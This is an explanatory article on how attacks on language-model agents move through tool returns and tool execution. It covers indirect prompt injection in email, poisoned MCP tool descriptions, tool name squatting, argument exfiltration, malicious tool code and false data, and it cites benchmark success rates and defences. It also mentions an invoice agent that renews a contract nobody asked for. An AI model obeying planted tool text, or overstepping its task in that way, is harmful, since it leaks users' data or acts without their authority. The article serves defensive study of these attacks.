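# Tool-return and action-execution stages in attacks on language-model agents

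## What are the tool-return and action-execution stages?

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task by repeatedly prompting it, running the tool calls it writes, and feeding the results back to it. Developers can connect any tool, such as a web search, a mailbox or a payment service. A tool call is structured output that names a function and its arguments, and it has no effect until other software runs it. The application is everything around the model: the orchestration code, the tools, the credentials, the approval steps and the systems that the tools reach.

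Agents have two stages that a plain chatbot lacks. In the tool-return stage, a tool sends back data, and the application adds it to the model's context, which is the text from which the model produces its next output. In the action-execution stage, the application runs a tool call that changes or discloses something outside the model. An attacker who can write into a tool return can influence the model without talking to it. If that influence affects a tool call, the attacker can use the agent's permissions. Because the application runs the call, the attack can continue well after the model has produced its output.

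### The agent loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described an early form of the pattern in *ReAct*. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google language model, to alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations. For question answering, the model could only search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. None of these actions could change anything in the world, and no attacker was involved, but the returned text still affected what the model did next. Of the failed question-answering runs that the researchers labelled by hand, 23% were traced to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering its line of reasoning.

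Commercial interfaces now follow the same cycle with far more consequential tools. One round goes like this:

1. **Context.** The application assembles the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the record of earlier rounds.
2. **Model inference.** The model reads all of it and produces output.
3. **Tool call.** The output may contain one or more calls, each with a function name and arguments.
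4. **Checks by the application.** The application can refuse a call, restrict its arguments or ask a person to approve it.
5. **Execution.** The application runs the calls that remain.
6. **Tool return.** The application adds the results, including error messages, to the context.
7. **Next inference.** The model reads the enlarged context, and the cycle repeats until it writes no further calls.

The fourth step, examining the model's request before it is carried out, is easy to leave out. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a five-step flow that goes directly from receiving a tool call to executing code with its arguments. The basic loop in Anthropic's *How tool use works* likewise goes from the model's request to running the tool. Both companies make clear that the model only requests a tool call and other software runs it. Whether anything examines the request in between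 depends on what the developer adds.

Whether a developer can check a tool call before it executes also depends on where the tool runs. Most tools run in the developer's own code, so the developer can add a check there. For a few, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the calls on its own servers, and several searches may take place before any response reaches the developer. Execution is usually complete by then, so the developer can decide beforehand whether to enable such a tool but can't inspect each call before it executes.

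A compact notation helps to keep the steps apart. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper that proposes a defence for agents, write $T_u$ for the user's task and $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of tools. At step $t$ the context is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

that is, the task plus all earlier actions and observations. The model, treated as a policy $\pi$, then samples an action $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The action consists of optional text and a set of tool calls $C_t$. Running the calls yields the observations $O_t$, which join the history to form $H_{t+1}$. If $C_t$ is empty, the run ends.

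This passes straight from the calls to their results. Writing $E_t \subseteq C_t$ for the calls that the application actually lets through makes room for the checks, and one round becomes

$$H_t \rightarrow A_t \rightarrow C_t \rightarrow E_t \rightarrow O_t \rightarrow H_{t+1}.$$

This chain has two trust boundaries. At $O_t$, text that anyone may have written enters a context that until then held only the words of the user, the developer and the model. At $E_t$, the model's output is executed with the user's authority, so the mail server or bank receives a valid request from a valid account. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Between these two points, the model receives both data and instructions through a single input channel. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial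 Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. They compare it with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits that single channel by putting instructions where the model will read them, to override the ones it should follow. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, such as someone who uses only the chat window to persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instructions in material that the model reads while serving someone else. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two by what the attacker controls, which is query access in the direct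 form and, in the indirect form, a resource such as a document or web page that the system will take in at run time. They add that the user is often the victim of the indirect form. This matters for defence because the user's request is genuine and the hostile text arrives through a tool that the user wanted the agent to use.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) set out indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and that letting a model process untrusted text resembles executing arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion engines, and on applications they built themselves. An attacker can deliver the injected text passively,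 such as on a web page that a search might fetch, or actively, such as by emailing a mailbox that an assistant reads. They also raised the possibility of attacks on personal assistants that read mail, access private data and send mail with no human step in between.

The definition is awkward to apply when a user lets outside content decide what the agent does. Suppose a user tells an agent to complete every item on a to-do list that a stranger can edit. The stranger can then have the agent do almost anything by adding an item, without overriding the user's instruction. The defence by He and colleagues is not meant to cover such cases, but it does cover partial delegation. For example, if the user wants a message to go to one colleague when a web page is in English and to another when it is not, the page's language may legitimately determine which of the two receives it, but nothing on the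 page should cause the agent to send it to a third person.

### The mail assistant

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarise an inbox. The assistant has one tool that reads messages and another that forwards them. An attacker has sent the user a message containing instructions to forward private mail to the attacker's address.

At step 1 the model writes a call to read the inbox, and the application runs it. Nothing is wrong yet, because the user asked for this. The return $O_1$ contains the attacker's message among the ordinary ones, so $H_2$ now contains both the user's request and the planted instructions. Four things can happen next.

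| Outcome | What the model writes at step 2 | What the application does | Effect outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | A summary, with no tool call | Shows the summary | None |
| Blocked | A forwarding call | Refuses to run it | None |
| Undelivered | A forwarding call | Runs it | The mail never arrives |
| Delivered | A forwarding call | Runs it | The attacker has the private mail |

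The user may be unable to tell "ignored" from "blocked", since no mail leaves in either case, but "blocked" is a much worse sign about the system. The attacker has already taken control of the model's behaviour, and only the application's check protects the user's privacy. "Undelivered" is worse still, because the model and the application have both failed, and only a mistyped address or a filter at the mail provider has prevented the harm. A log of tool calls may not distinguish "undelivered" from "delivered", because a mail service can accept a message and bounce it later.

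An attack doesn't necessarily end when an action is refused or fails. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an error flag that developers can set on a tool result to inform the model that something went wrong. The model then gets another turn with the planted instructions still in its context, and it may try the action again or give up on it.

Some attacks through the inbox never reach action execution. The planted message could ask for a false summary of somebody else's email, a kind of manipulation that Greshake and colleagues also describe. A model that complied would write no tool call at step 2, so anyone looking only at tool calls would record the run as "ignored".

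The attack in this example also depends on what the user asked for. Summarising needs no forwarding tool, so an application that withheld the tool for this task would stop the attack, whatever the model wrote. If the user had instead asked the assistant to send a report based on the inbox, the attacker might only need to change the report's recipient. He et al. call the first kind of adversary control-flow-based and the second data-flow-based. They consider the second harder to defend against in general, because restricting the tools doesn't help when the attack uses the same ones as the task.

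How often does an attack get from one stage to the next? Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, offer unusually detailed counts from a public contest on a scenario close to this one. Contestants wrote an email to a simulated assistant. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or to answer a question about them, and the contestant won if the assistant called its mail-sending tool with a set recipient and set content. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 against two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, and drew about 371,000 submissions. In some 362,000 of them the assistant retrieved the planted email. After that the numbers fall quickly:

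| Stage reached | Attacks that escaped detection | Attacks that a detector flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Email retrieved and screened | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the mail tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Recipient was right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was right as well | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of submissions got through every stage. About 4% of the undetected emails produced a tool call, compared with nearly 19% of the flagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this difference as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal. More than half of the undetected attacks that triggered the tool failed at the argument stages because the call had the wrong recipient or content.

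These figures come from a contest and are not a reliable guide to a working mailbox. Contestants knew which defences were in place, received feedback on each objective and faced no penalty for failed attempts, so the totals include a great deal of trial and error. The detectors also checked the incoming email at the tool return, whereas the "blocked" outcome in the running example comes from a check on the outgoing call. The organisers judged success from the tool call itself, so their counts cannot separate "undelivered" from "delivered".

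### A position in a loop

Attacks often don't go through the stages once each, in the order the tables list them. What one action returns becomes input to the next inference, so the stages are positions in a loop. An attack can reach the same stage several times.

Greshake and colleagues describe a two-part injection in which a short planted text directs the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. $O_1$ contains the short text, $E_2$ is the fetch, $O_2$ contains the longer text, and the damaging call comes at $E_3$ or later, so an action execution precedes the tool return that contains most of the attack. The gap between the first tool return and the damaging call can be much longer if the model copies the instructions into a memory that it reads in a later session. The attack can also spread between agents. When a mail assistant forwards a planted message to the user's contacts, the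 forwarding is an action execution, and the message becomes a tool return for each contact's assistant that reads it. Greshake and colleagues compared such prompts to computer worms.

For this reason, He and colleagues judge success over the whole run. They count an attack as successful if $\Phi_{T_m}(\tau) = 1$, where $\tau$ is the trajectory (the sequence of actions), $T_m$ is the attacker's task, and $\Phi$ is a test of whether the run accomplished that task. The hostile text may be in any one of the run's observations, or in several, so locating an attack requires the step number as well as the name of the stage.

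### Two meanings of "lifecycle"

Writers on AI security use "lifecycle" for two different sequences, so "stage" is ambiguous too. The lifecycle of a system runs from training to deployment. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by where they fall in this sequence. Poisoning training data is a training-stage attack, and planting text for a deployed model to read is a deployment-stage attack. The lifecycle of an attack runs from entry, through hijacking of the model and execution of an action, to impact. The phrase "life cycle stages of attack" in the NIST abstract could refer to either sequence, although the classification that follows concerns the system.

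All four outcomes of the mail example occur during deployment in the system's lifecycle, but the attack reaches a different stage of its own lifecycle in each. Entry occurs in every case, when the planted message arrives in $O_1$. The attack stops there if the model ignores the text, at hijacking if the application blocks the call, and at execution if delivery fails. It reaches impact only if the attacker receives the mail.

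Anthropic also uses the term "tool-call lifecycle" for the handling of a single call, from the model's request to the returned result or error. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, divide the lifecycle of agent communication by whether the agent is communicating with a user, another agent, or the environment, which includes tools. Reading the planted message and forwarding the private mail would both belong to the environment stage.

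## How can a tool or the data it returns carry an attack?

In the mail example, neither tool was malicious, and the attacker only had to send an email. Many agents also use tools that strangers wrote, which gives an attacker more places to start. Every tool has a name and description that the model reads before any call, arguments that the model fills in, code that runs when the application executes the call, and a return. These entry points differ in what the attacker must control and whether the attack must deceive the model.

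| Entry point | What the attacker must control | What the model reads | Must the model be deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | The tool's listing | The text, before any call | Yes, unless a malicious tool has taken over a legitimate tool's name |
| Arguments | The tool's parameter list | A field to fill in | Only into treating the field as routine |
| Code | The tool's implementation | Nothing | No, once the agent uses the tool |
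| Return with instructions | The tool, or a source that an honest tool reads | The instructions, after the call | Yes |
| Return with a false fact | The tool, or a source that an honest tool reads | A plausible value | Yes, but only into believing the value |

### The Model Context Protocol

Much of the recent research on malicious tools concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, developers had to rebuild a tool's connection for each platform. Kong and colleagues report that hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, have announced support for it.

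An MCP server is a program that runs on the user's machine or elsewhere and offers tools. A client inside the application requests a list of the server's tools, and the application puts their names and descriptions into the model's context. When the model writes a tool call, the client passes it to the server, which runs the tool and sends back the result.

For security, the important change is in who writes the descriptions. A developer who builds a tool into an application also writes its description. With MCP, the server's operator writes it, and public marketplaces let almost anyone publish a server. Outside text can therefore be in the context before any tool has returned anything. If $D_t$ stands for the tool list as the model reads it at step $t$, the model's choice of action becomes

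$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid D_t, H_t).$$

A hostile tool return changes the history $H_t$, whereas a hostile tool description changes $D_t$, and the model rereads that description at every step while the tool stays on the list.

### Names and descriptions

In tool-description poisoning, the attacker puts instructions in the text that explains a tool. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. For example, the description of a currency converter could include an instruction to copy a private file using the agent's ordinary file tools.

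In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this attack with several others. They collected 304 working tools from an MCP marketplace and altered some of them to produce 405 attack tools. They combined these with 65 user tasks, such as looking up a research paper, and six attacker goals to make 2,000 test cases, which they ran on ten models. The attacker in their scenario can publish a server and plant text in outside files, but can't change the user's request or the model. The tools really ran, and for most attacks the researchers judged success by inspecting the workspace afterwards, for instance to see whether a phone number in a file had changed.

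The benchmark divides an agent's use of tools into task planning, tool invocation and response handling. A tool's name and description belong to planning, its arguments to invocation, and the data it returns to response handling. The benchmark has no category for a tool whose code causes harm directly.

Instructions in a description succeeded in 20% of cases on average, but Llama 3.3 70B never followed them and Claude 4 Sonnet followed them in 67% of cases.

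Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to make the agent choose a malicious copy of a tool over the original. One copy had a nearly identical name, and another had an advertisement in its description. Being chosen does no harm by itself, so they combined each trick with a second attack, a fake error message containing instructions. The fake error message succeeded in 39% of cases when the agent had no legitimate version of the tool. When the original was also available, the success rate fell to 15% with the lookalike name and 30% with the advertisement. Zhang and colleagues write that combined attacks do better than their parts. This is true when the attacker poisons both the description and the return of one tool (53% to 56%), but not when the malicious tool first has to compete with a legitimate one.

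A description can also present a malicious tool as a normal part of the job. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*. WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent. Web pages often load scripts from other companies, such as advertising networks, and the attacker in this study controls one of those scripts and uses it to change the page's tools. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: a knowledge-base search, a sales report, a shop checkout and a driver update. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server. In their set-up, the call always sent the data.

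A description that presented the tool as a compulsory step succeeded in 59% of runs. The agents still completed 81% of the users' tasks, so users might not notice the attack, although the researchers didn't test this with real users. Hiding the instruction in 1,203 words of compliance language succeeded in 72% of runs with Gemini and 35% with GPT-5.4, but in none of the 40 runs with Claude. The agents never called an injected tool with a neutral name and description.

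Smaller details of the listing had less consistent effects. One such detail is a label stating that the tool only reads data. In one test, where the malicious tool also had a businesslike name, this label alone produced an 87% success rate. In a broader test across all four tasks, a tool with the label averaged only 6%. The label's influence evidently depends heavily on the tool's name, the surrounding wording and the task.

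### Replacing a tool

An attacker can also take over a tool name that the agent already has reason to use. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the hostile script removed a legitimate tool and registered a malicious one under the same name. In the second, known as name squatting, the script registered the name before the legitimate tool was registered.

The model then correctly chooses a tool by name, but the application runs the wrong code. Better judgement by the model helps little, because there may be nothing suspicious in what it reads. Against newer models, replacement succeeded in 94% of runs and name squatting in 100%. Both attacks had succeeded every time against the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the newer models brought almost no improvement.

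The agents completed only 17% of the users' tasks under name squatting and 18% under replacement. Lee and colleagues attribute these low rates to how they built their malicious tools, which stalled the work at the first step, so the rates don't necessarily mean that the attacks are easy to notice. An attacker who knew the original tool could return plausible success messages, and the task would probably continue.

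They also varied the moment of replacement. It always succeeded when it was complete before the agent started. It always failed at three later moments:

- after the agent had read the tool list, but before the model chose a tool;
- after the model had chosen, but before the call went out;
- after the first call.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the malicious tool must be in place before the target's first use. Their figures suggest an earlier limit, since two of the three failures also came before the first use. Yet in the main experiment, the script replaced the tool after the agent had started but before its first call, and the attack succeeded in 94% of runs. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results, which together support only the conclusion that the tool has to be replaced before the first call.

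The attacker's work is finished before any tool returns data. The harm appears later, when the application executes a call with a familiar name and sensible arguments. Someone reading the call log would probably place the attack at action execution, although it began during tool registration. A classification of stages that starts with tool returns would miss the registration stage.

Misleading descriptions had no such sharp limit, but the "compulsory step" description worked less often the later the script added it. It succeeded in 82% of runs when added before any sensitive data had entered the context, 62% when added after that data had entered, and 28% when added just before the final action. The model can still read a late description, but fewer steps remain for the description to influence.

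The two attacks also called for different defences. Tying each tool name to the source that first registered it reduced the success rate of replacement and squatting to zero. Lee and colleagues enforced this in their own test software, with a substitute for the browser's native WebMCP, so the result shows that the idea can work but not how much overhead it would add in real browsers.

### Arguments

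A malicious tool can collect data through its arguments. The attacker defines an argument that the tool doesn't need, the model fills it in, and the application sends the data to the tool when it runs the call. For example, a translation tool connected to the mail assistant might have a "background" field, which the model might fill with the contents of the inbox.

This attack was the most successful in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, with a success rate of 77% on average and 99% for GPT-5. They conclude that models are least secure at tool invocation. However, the comparison is uneven because the extra argument was only for the name of the language model, and they counted the attack as successful if the agent supplied one. The other attacks required more serious actions, such as altering a file or stopping a process. An agent that discloses its model's name might still refuse to reveal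 sensitive information such as a password.

Lee and colleagues tested a more sensitive request by writing argument descriptions that encouraged the agent to include confidential context, while keeping the tool's main description neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the tool every time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. This was a small supplementary test, but it suggests that some models follow instructions in argument descriptions and others largely ignore them.

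Filtering the arguments sent to tools is also a practical way to stop a leak. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues restricted which fields third-party tools could receive. The agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. Zhang and colleagues point out that such filtering can break legitimate work, because a call may fail if the application removes an argument the tool requires.

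### Malicious code in a working tool

A tool can have an accurate description, require nothing unusual and return correct results while its code also carries out an attack. The mail assistant's reading tool could copy every message to an attacker as it fetched the inbox. The model would have no evidence of this, since it never reads the code.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined what malicious code in a tool can reach. A tool on the user's machine generally has the same file access as the agent. Those files may include the agent's stored memory, its document collection, and passwords or keys for other services, so malicious code can steal a key that never appeared in the model's context. The tool receives the user's prompt or the results of earlier calls only if the agent passes them as arguments.

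The attacker still has to get the tool installed and used. They mainly need to deceive the user who installs it. After that, the agent has an ordinary reason to call the tool if it does its advertised job well.

Hu and colleagues defined 13 kinds of malicious behaviour, including stealing credentials, corrupting the agent's memory, deleting or encrypting files, and taking over the processor. They used coding models to write 1,300 malicious functions and tested each one in a controlled environment. They then built functions like these into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces. The safety training of commercial coding models didn't prevent them from writing the malicious code, and a working function cost between one and four US cents.

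The researchers sampled 130 of the combined tools and ran them by hand, without an agent choosing or calling them. All 130 performed both their advertised function and the malicious one. This supports the claim that a useful tool can contain harmful code, but the test did not measure how often users would install such a tool or agents would select it.

Security scanners were a poor safeguard. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, missed at least 98% of the altered tools for every kind of behaviour. The researchers also tried treating a tool as suspect if any of six scanners flagged it. This missed between 0.5% and 22% of the altered tools, depending on the behaviour, but flagged more than half of the code repositories that held benign tools. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged benign tools and found nothing explicitly malicious, so part of the combined scanner's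 apparent success came from flagging ordinary code.

If a tool runs only on a remote server, a scanner may have no code to examine. But the attacker's code can take less data, because it receives only what the agent sends and has no direct access to the user's files.

This kind of damage happens during action execution, before the return reaches the model, so screening the return can't prevent it. The return itself may be entirely genuine.

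### Returns that contain instructions

An attacker may control the tool itself, or only data that a legitimate tool reads, such as the planted email in the mail example. Zhang and colleagues tested both. In two of their attacks, a malicious tool replaced its normal result with instructions disguised as either a new user message or an error that the agent had to resolve. In a third, which they call retrieval injection, a legitimate tool read a file to which the attacker had added instructions.

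The table gives the success rates of the five attacks that the benchmark tested singly. The last column also includes seven combined attacks.

| Model | Instructions in description | Extra argument | Return posing as user | Return posing as error | Instructions in retrieved file | All 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 93% | 66% | 85% | 75% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 95% | 92% | 65% | 40% | 59% |
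| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67% | 94% | 47% | 66% | 40% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% | 83% | 69% | 67% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 64% | 27% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 99% | 0% | 1% | 30% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 36% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2% | 63% | 34% | 26% | 15% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 59% | 43% | 17% | 0% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 46% | 35% | 19% | 0% | 20% |
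| Average | 20% | 77% | 46% | 39% | 20% | 40% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool return made to look like a user message, but it followed instructions in a tool description about half the time. GPT-4o-mini did nearly the opposite. Averaging over all attacks or testing only one entry point hides this difference. Screening only tool returns would address most of GPT-4o-mini's weakness but leave much of GPT-5's.

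Instructions in a retrieved file succeeded less often than instructions from a malicious tool. The agent's situation also differed, because the malicious tools returned no useful answer, while the retrieved file still contained what the user had asked for, such as museum opening hours. The agent could therefore finish the task using the file and ignore the rest of it. The retrieval figures are all multiples of five, which suggests a small number of cases.

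Zhang and colleagues treat tool returns that imitate user messages or errors as attacks that MCP introduced, but any tool that returns text can return these, with or without MCP. They also argue that more capable models are more vulnerable, because carrying out these attacks requires skill with tools. That helps to explain the low attack rate for Llama 3.1 8B, which completed only 34% of its ordinary tasks under attack and may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. But GPT-5 completed 84% and still had a below-average attack rate, so capability doesn't fully explain vulnerability.

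Earlier experiments with ordinary function calling found that the attacker's request matters as much as the route. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted instructions into the last tool return of partly completed tasks. They tested nine models, all now old, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded.

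| What the instructions asked for | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the user's personal details to the attacker | 78% | 99% | 86% |
| Abandon the task for a different one | 10% | 51% | 26% |
| Change the form or content of the answer | 7% | 37% | 35% |

The data theft was both the most harmful request and the most successful. Its instructions let the agent return to the user's task after sending the details, which may have helped, whereas the second attack required the agent to give up the task. GPT-4o's completion rate fell by only about two percentage points under the data theft, so checking whether the user got a good answer would rarely have revealed it.

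Within each of the three open model families, the larger version was less likely to abandon its task but more likely to obey a request about its answer. Xiong and colleagues suggest that such requests resemble normal user instructions, which larger models are better at following.

### Returns that contain a false fact

Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to send a contract to a supplier, and a directory tool returns an address that belongs to an attacker. The returned data contains no instruction, but the assistant sends the contract to the attacker while trying to do what the user asked.

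Indirect prompt injection requires planted instructions, and a false address in a directory isn't an instruction. It has no effect unless the user's task calls for an address. A model that perfectly separated data from instructions would ignore a planted command to forward mail but would still use the false address, because the directory is supposed to supply addresses. Some would still call this an injection because, in both attacks, an outsider controls material that the agent reads at run time.

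False data can achieve what He and colleagues call a data-flow attack, such as changing a recipient, without giving the model any instruction. Filters that search for commands would therefore miss a false address. To defend against this, the application would have to compare the address with a second source, restrict the possible recipients, or ask the user to confirm.

Some returns fall between the two. In one of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, a tool returns a message that another tool has replaced it, with an instruction to use the replacement. Without the instruction, the message would be only a false statement, but a sensible agent might still switch tools. The grammar of a return is therefore an unreliable test, and it is more useful to ask whether the user's task gave the tool authority over the matter. For example, an agent may rely on a directory for a supplier's address, but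 not for which other tools to use.

Neither the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues nor the attacks by Xiong and colleagues isolate a tool return whose only fault is a false fact. The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Xiong and colleagues, which involved no attacker. They added a tool call with one wrong argument value to partly completed tasks and included its result, so the agent received real data for the wrong request.

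Task completion fell by 2 percentage points for GPT-4o, 14 for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 23 for the smaller InternLM2.5 model. The agents tended to trust the result and carry on. The larger Qwen2.5 model did little better than the smaller one, with a drop of 13 points, although it recovered almost completely when the argument was missing altogether. These agents could have noticed the mistaken call in their own history. When a correct call returns a false answer, the history contains no such mistake, and the agent can discover the error only by checking the answer against something else.

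## How does a manipulated tool call become a harmful action?

When the mail assistant obeys the planted message, it produces only a text request to forward private mail to an address the attacker chose. Several pieces of software, and sometimes a person, handle that request before any mail is sent. Each could stop it, but they have different information.

### From model output to outside effect

| Step | What could stop the forwarding call | What remains unknown at this step |
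|---|---|---|
| Parsing: the application extracts a function name and arguments | Malformed output or an unknown function | Whether a well-formed call is a good idea |
| Argument validation: the application checks formats and values | A recipient outside an approved list, or a password in the text | Whether the user wanted this recipient |
| Authorisation: the application or service checks permissions | An account that may not send mail | Whether sending is part of the task |
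| Approval: a person accepts or refuses | A reviewer who notices the strange address | What led the model to write the call |
| Execution: the application submits the request with a credential | An expired or narrower credential | Who influenced the request |
| Outside change: the mail service acts | The service's own rules, such as a ban on outside recipients | What the user originally asked for |

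An application may merge or skip some of these steps. Parsing offers little protection, since a manipulated model can write a well-formed call.

Argument validation can catch content that is recognisably wrong. GitHub (2025) added such a check to the MCP server that connects agents to its code-hosting service. The server scans the arguments of calls involving public repositories and, by default, blocks any call that contains an exposed secret, such as a credential. This kind of scan would probably miss a salary mentioned in an email, which lacks the distinctive format that credentials often have.

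Authorisation checks often confirm that an action is within an agent's limits without confirming that anyone asked for it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. This example has no attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same gap with planted instructions.

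A human reviewer can spot the gap if the approval request shows what is about to happen. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, rather than only the name of a familiar service. Even then, attackers can forge approval requests or make them differ from the action that follows, according to research cited in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run. Errico adds that agents can make hundreds of calls a minute, which leads reviewers to approve them without reading.

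The mail service is the last component that can block the action. Its rules apply no matter how thoroughly the attacker has manipulated the model, and OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. But the service usually has the least information about the task, with no record that the user only wanted a summary.

### Whose authority does the call use?

An agent can act with the user's authority, with a service account that many users share, or with a token that covers only the current task. This choice largely determines which data, accounts and systems a compromised agent can affect (its blast radius).

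An agent with the user's authority can access whatever the user can. This is convenient because the user doesn't have to predict what a task will need, but it also means that an agent asked to summarise one message can read and send all the others.

A shared service account can be worse. If the mail service receives only that account's credentials, it can't apply the limits of the person who made the request, and its log won't identify that person. These accounts also tend to have more permissions than they need. Errico mentions a calendar integration with administrator access to an entire workspace and a database reader that can also write. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, names excessive permissions as one of three causes of excessive agency.

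OpenAI recommends granting narrower access. When a user starts a task, the system creates a task token that records the user, the running agent, and the permitted purpose and scope. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular resource and action. For the summary, the mail assistant would receive permission to read the inbox but not to send mail, so the forwarding call would fail even if the application let it through.

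A narrow token works less well against data-flow attacks, such as changing the recipient of a report that the user asked the assistant to send. To stop that, the token would also have to specify the recipient.

### The confused deputy

The idea of a program misusing legitimate authority predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrote the records.

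Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority. It was supposed to write debugging output with the user's authority and statistics with its own, but it could not specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user could not choose the billing file for output without having a capability for it.

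The mail assistant, like the compiler, has access that the attacker lacks, and the attacker induces it to use its access to the mailbox. Every component may also be working as designed. Hardy observed that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong only when the compiler received the extra permission. Similarly, adding a forwarding tool can make a harmless summarising assistant dangerous without any change to the model.

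The analogy is weaker in tracking who asked for what. The compiler had separate code for debugging output and for statistics, so its programmers knew which authority each should use and lacked only a way to express it. A language model has no such separation, because the user's request and the attacker's text enter the same context. Requiring the model to declare whose authority it is using wouldn't solve this, since a manipulated model could wrongly name the user.

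The attacks also differ in that Hardy's user filled in a field the compiler provided, which is closer to supplying a false address than to planting an instruction. The compiler combined its own authority with the user's, whereas an assistant logged in as the user has only the user's authority. An assistant running on a shared service account is closer to Hardy's case, because someone with few permissions may be able to use the account's permissions.

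Capabilities can still help if the application issues them before the model reads anything hostile. For "send this report to Anna", the application could grant permission to send only to Anna's address. This is harder for "reply to whoever wrote about the invoice", because the recipient's address is in the untrusted mail. CaMeL, a defence that plans tool calls without consulting outside data, has a similar difficulty when a task's next step depends on what the agent finds.

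He and colleagues instead try to infer from outside the model what caused a call. Their defence reruns the step with the returned text altered to weaken any instructions in it. If the proposed call disappears or changes substantially, the defence flags it as probably caused by the returned text. None of the fixed attacks in their tests succeeded, though the defence used roughly twice as many tokens. When attackers knew the defence and could keep refining their text, 6.6% of attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for defences that had done well against the fixed attacks. This kind of test can recover much of the missing information about who asked for an action, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

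### Permitted calls in a harmful sequence

An assistant may have permission to read private mail, open a stranger's message and send email. Each call can pass its own check while the sequence leaks the inbox. A check on single calls is a function $g(c_t, I)$ of the proposed call $c_t$ and the identity $I$ under which it would run. Detecting the leak also requires the history $H_t$, which makes the check $g(c_t, I, H_t)$.

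Errico builds the specification around this difference. Some actions, such as deleting a production database, are always forbidden. Others depend on context. Sending email is normally acceptable, but it is suspicious just after the agent has read customer records. Deleting records is normally suspicious, but not if the user asked to clean up test data. If the context isn't enough to decide, the system postpones the action until it has more information. The specification describes what a good check should do, but the check still has to infer the user's intention from a history that may contain the attacker's text.

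Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler test that doesn't require judging intent. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally.

An agent can leak data without sending a message. A tool that loads an image from a web address can pass data to whoever runs the server at that address, and so can a link that the user clicks. The agent has to read both the hostile text and the private data before the leak, but it can read them in either order.

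Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three properties. The low success rate in the email contest by Abdelnabi and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because an attacker who can keep rewording a message needs only one success. Willison similarly considers the 95% detection rate advertised for some filters a failing grade in web security.

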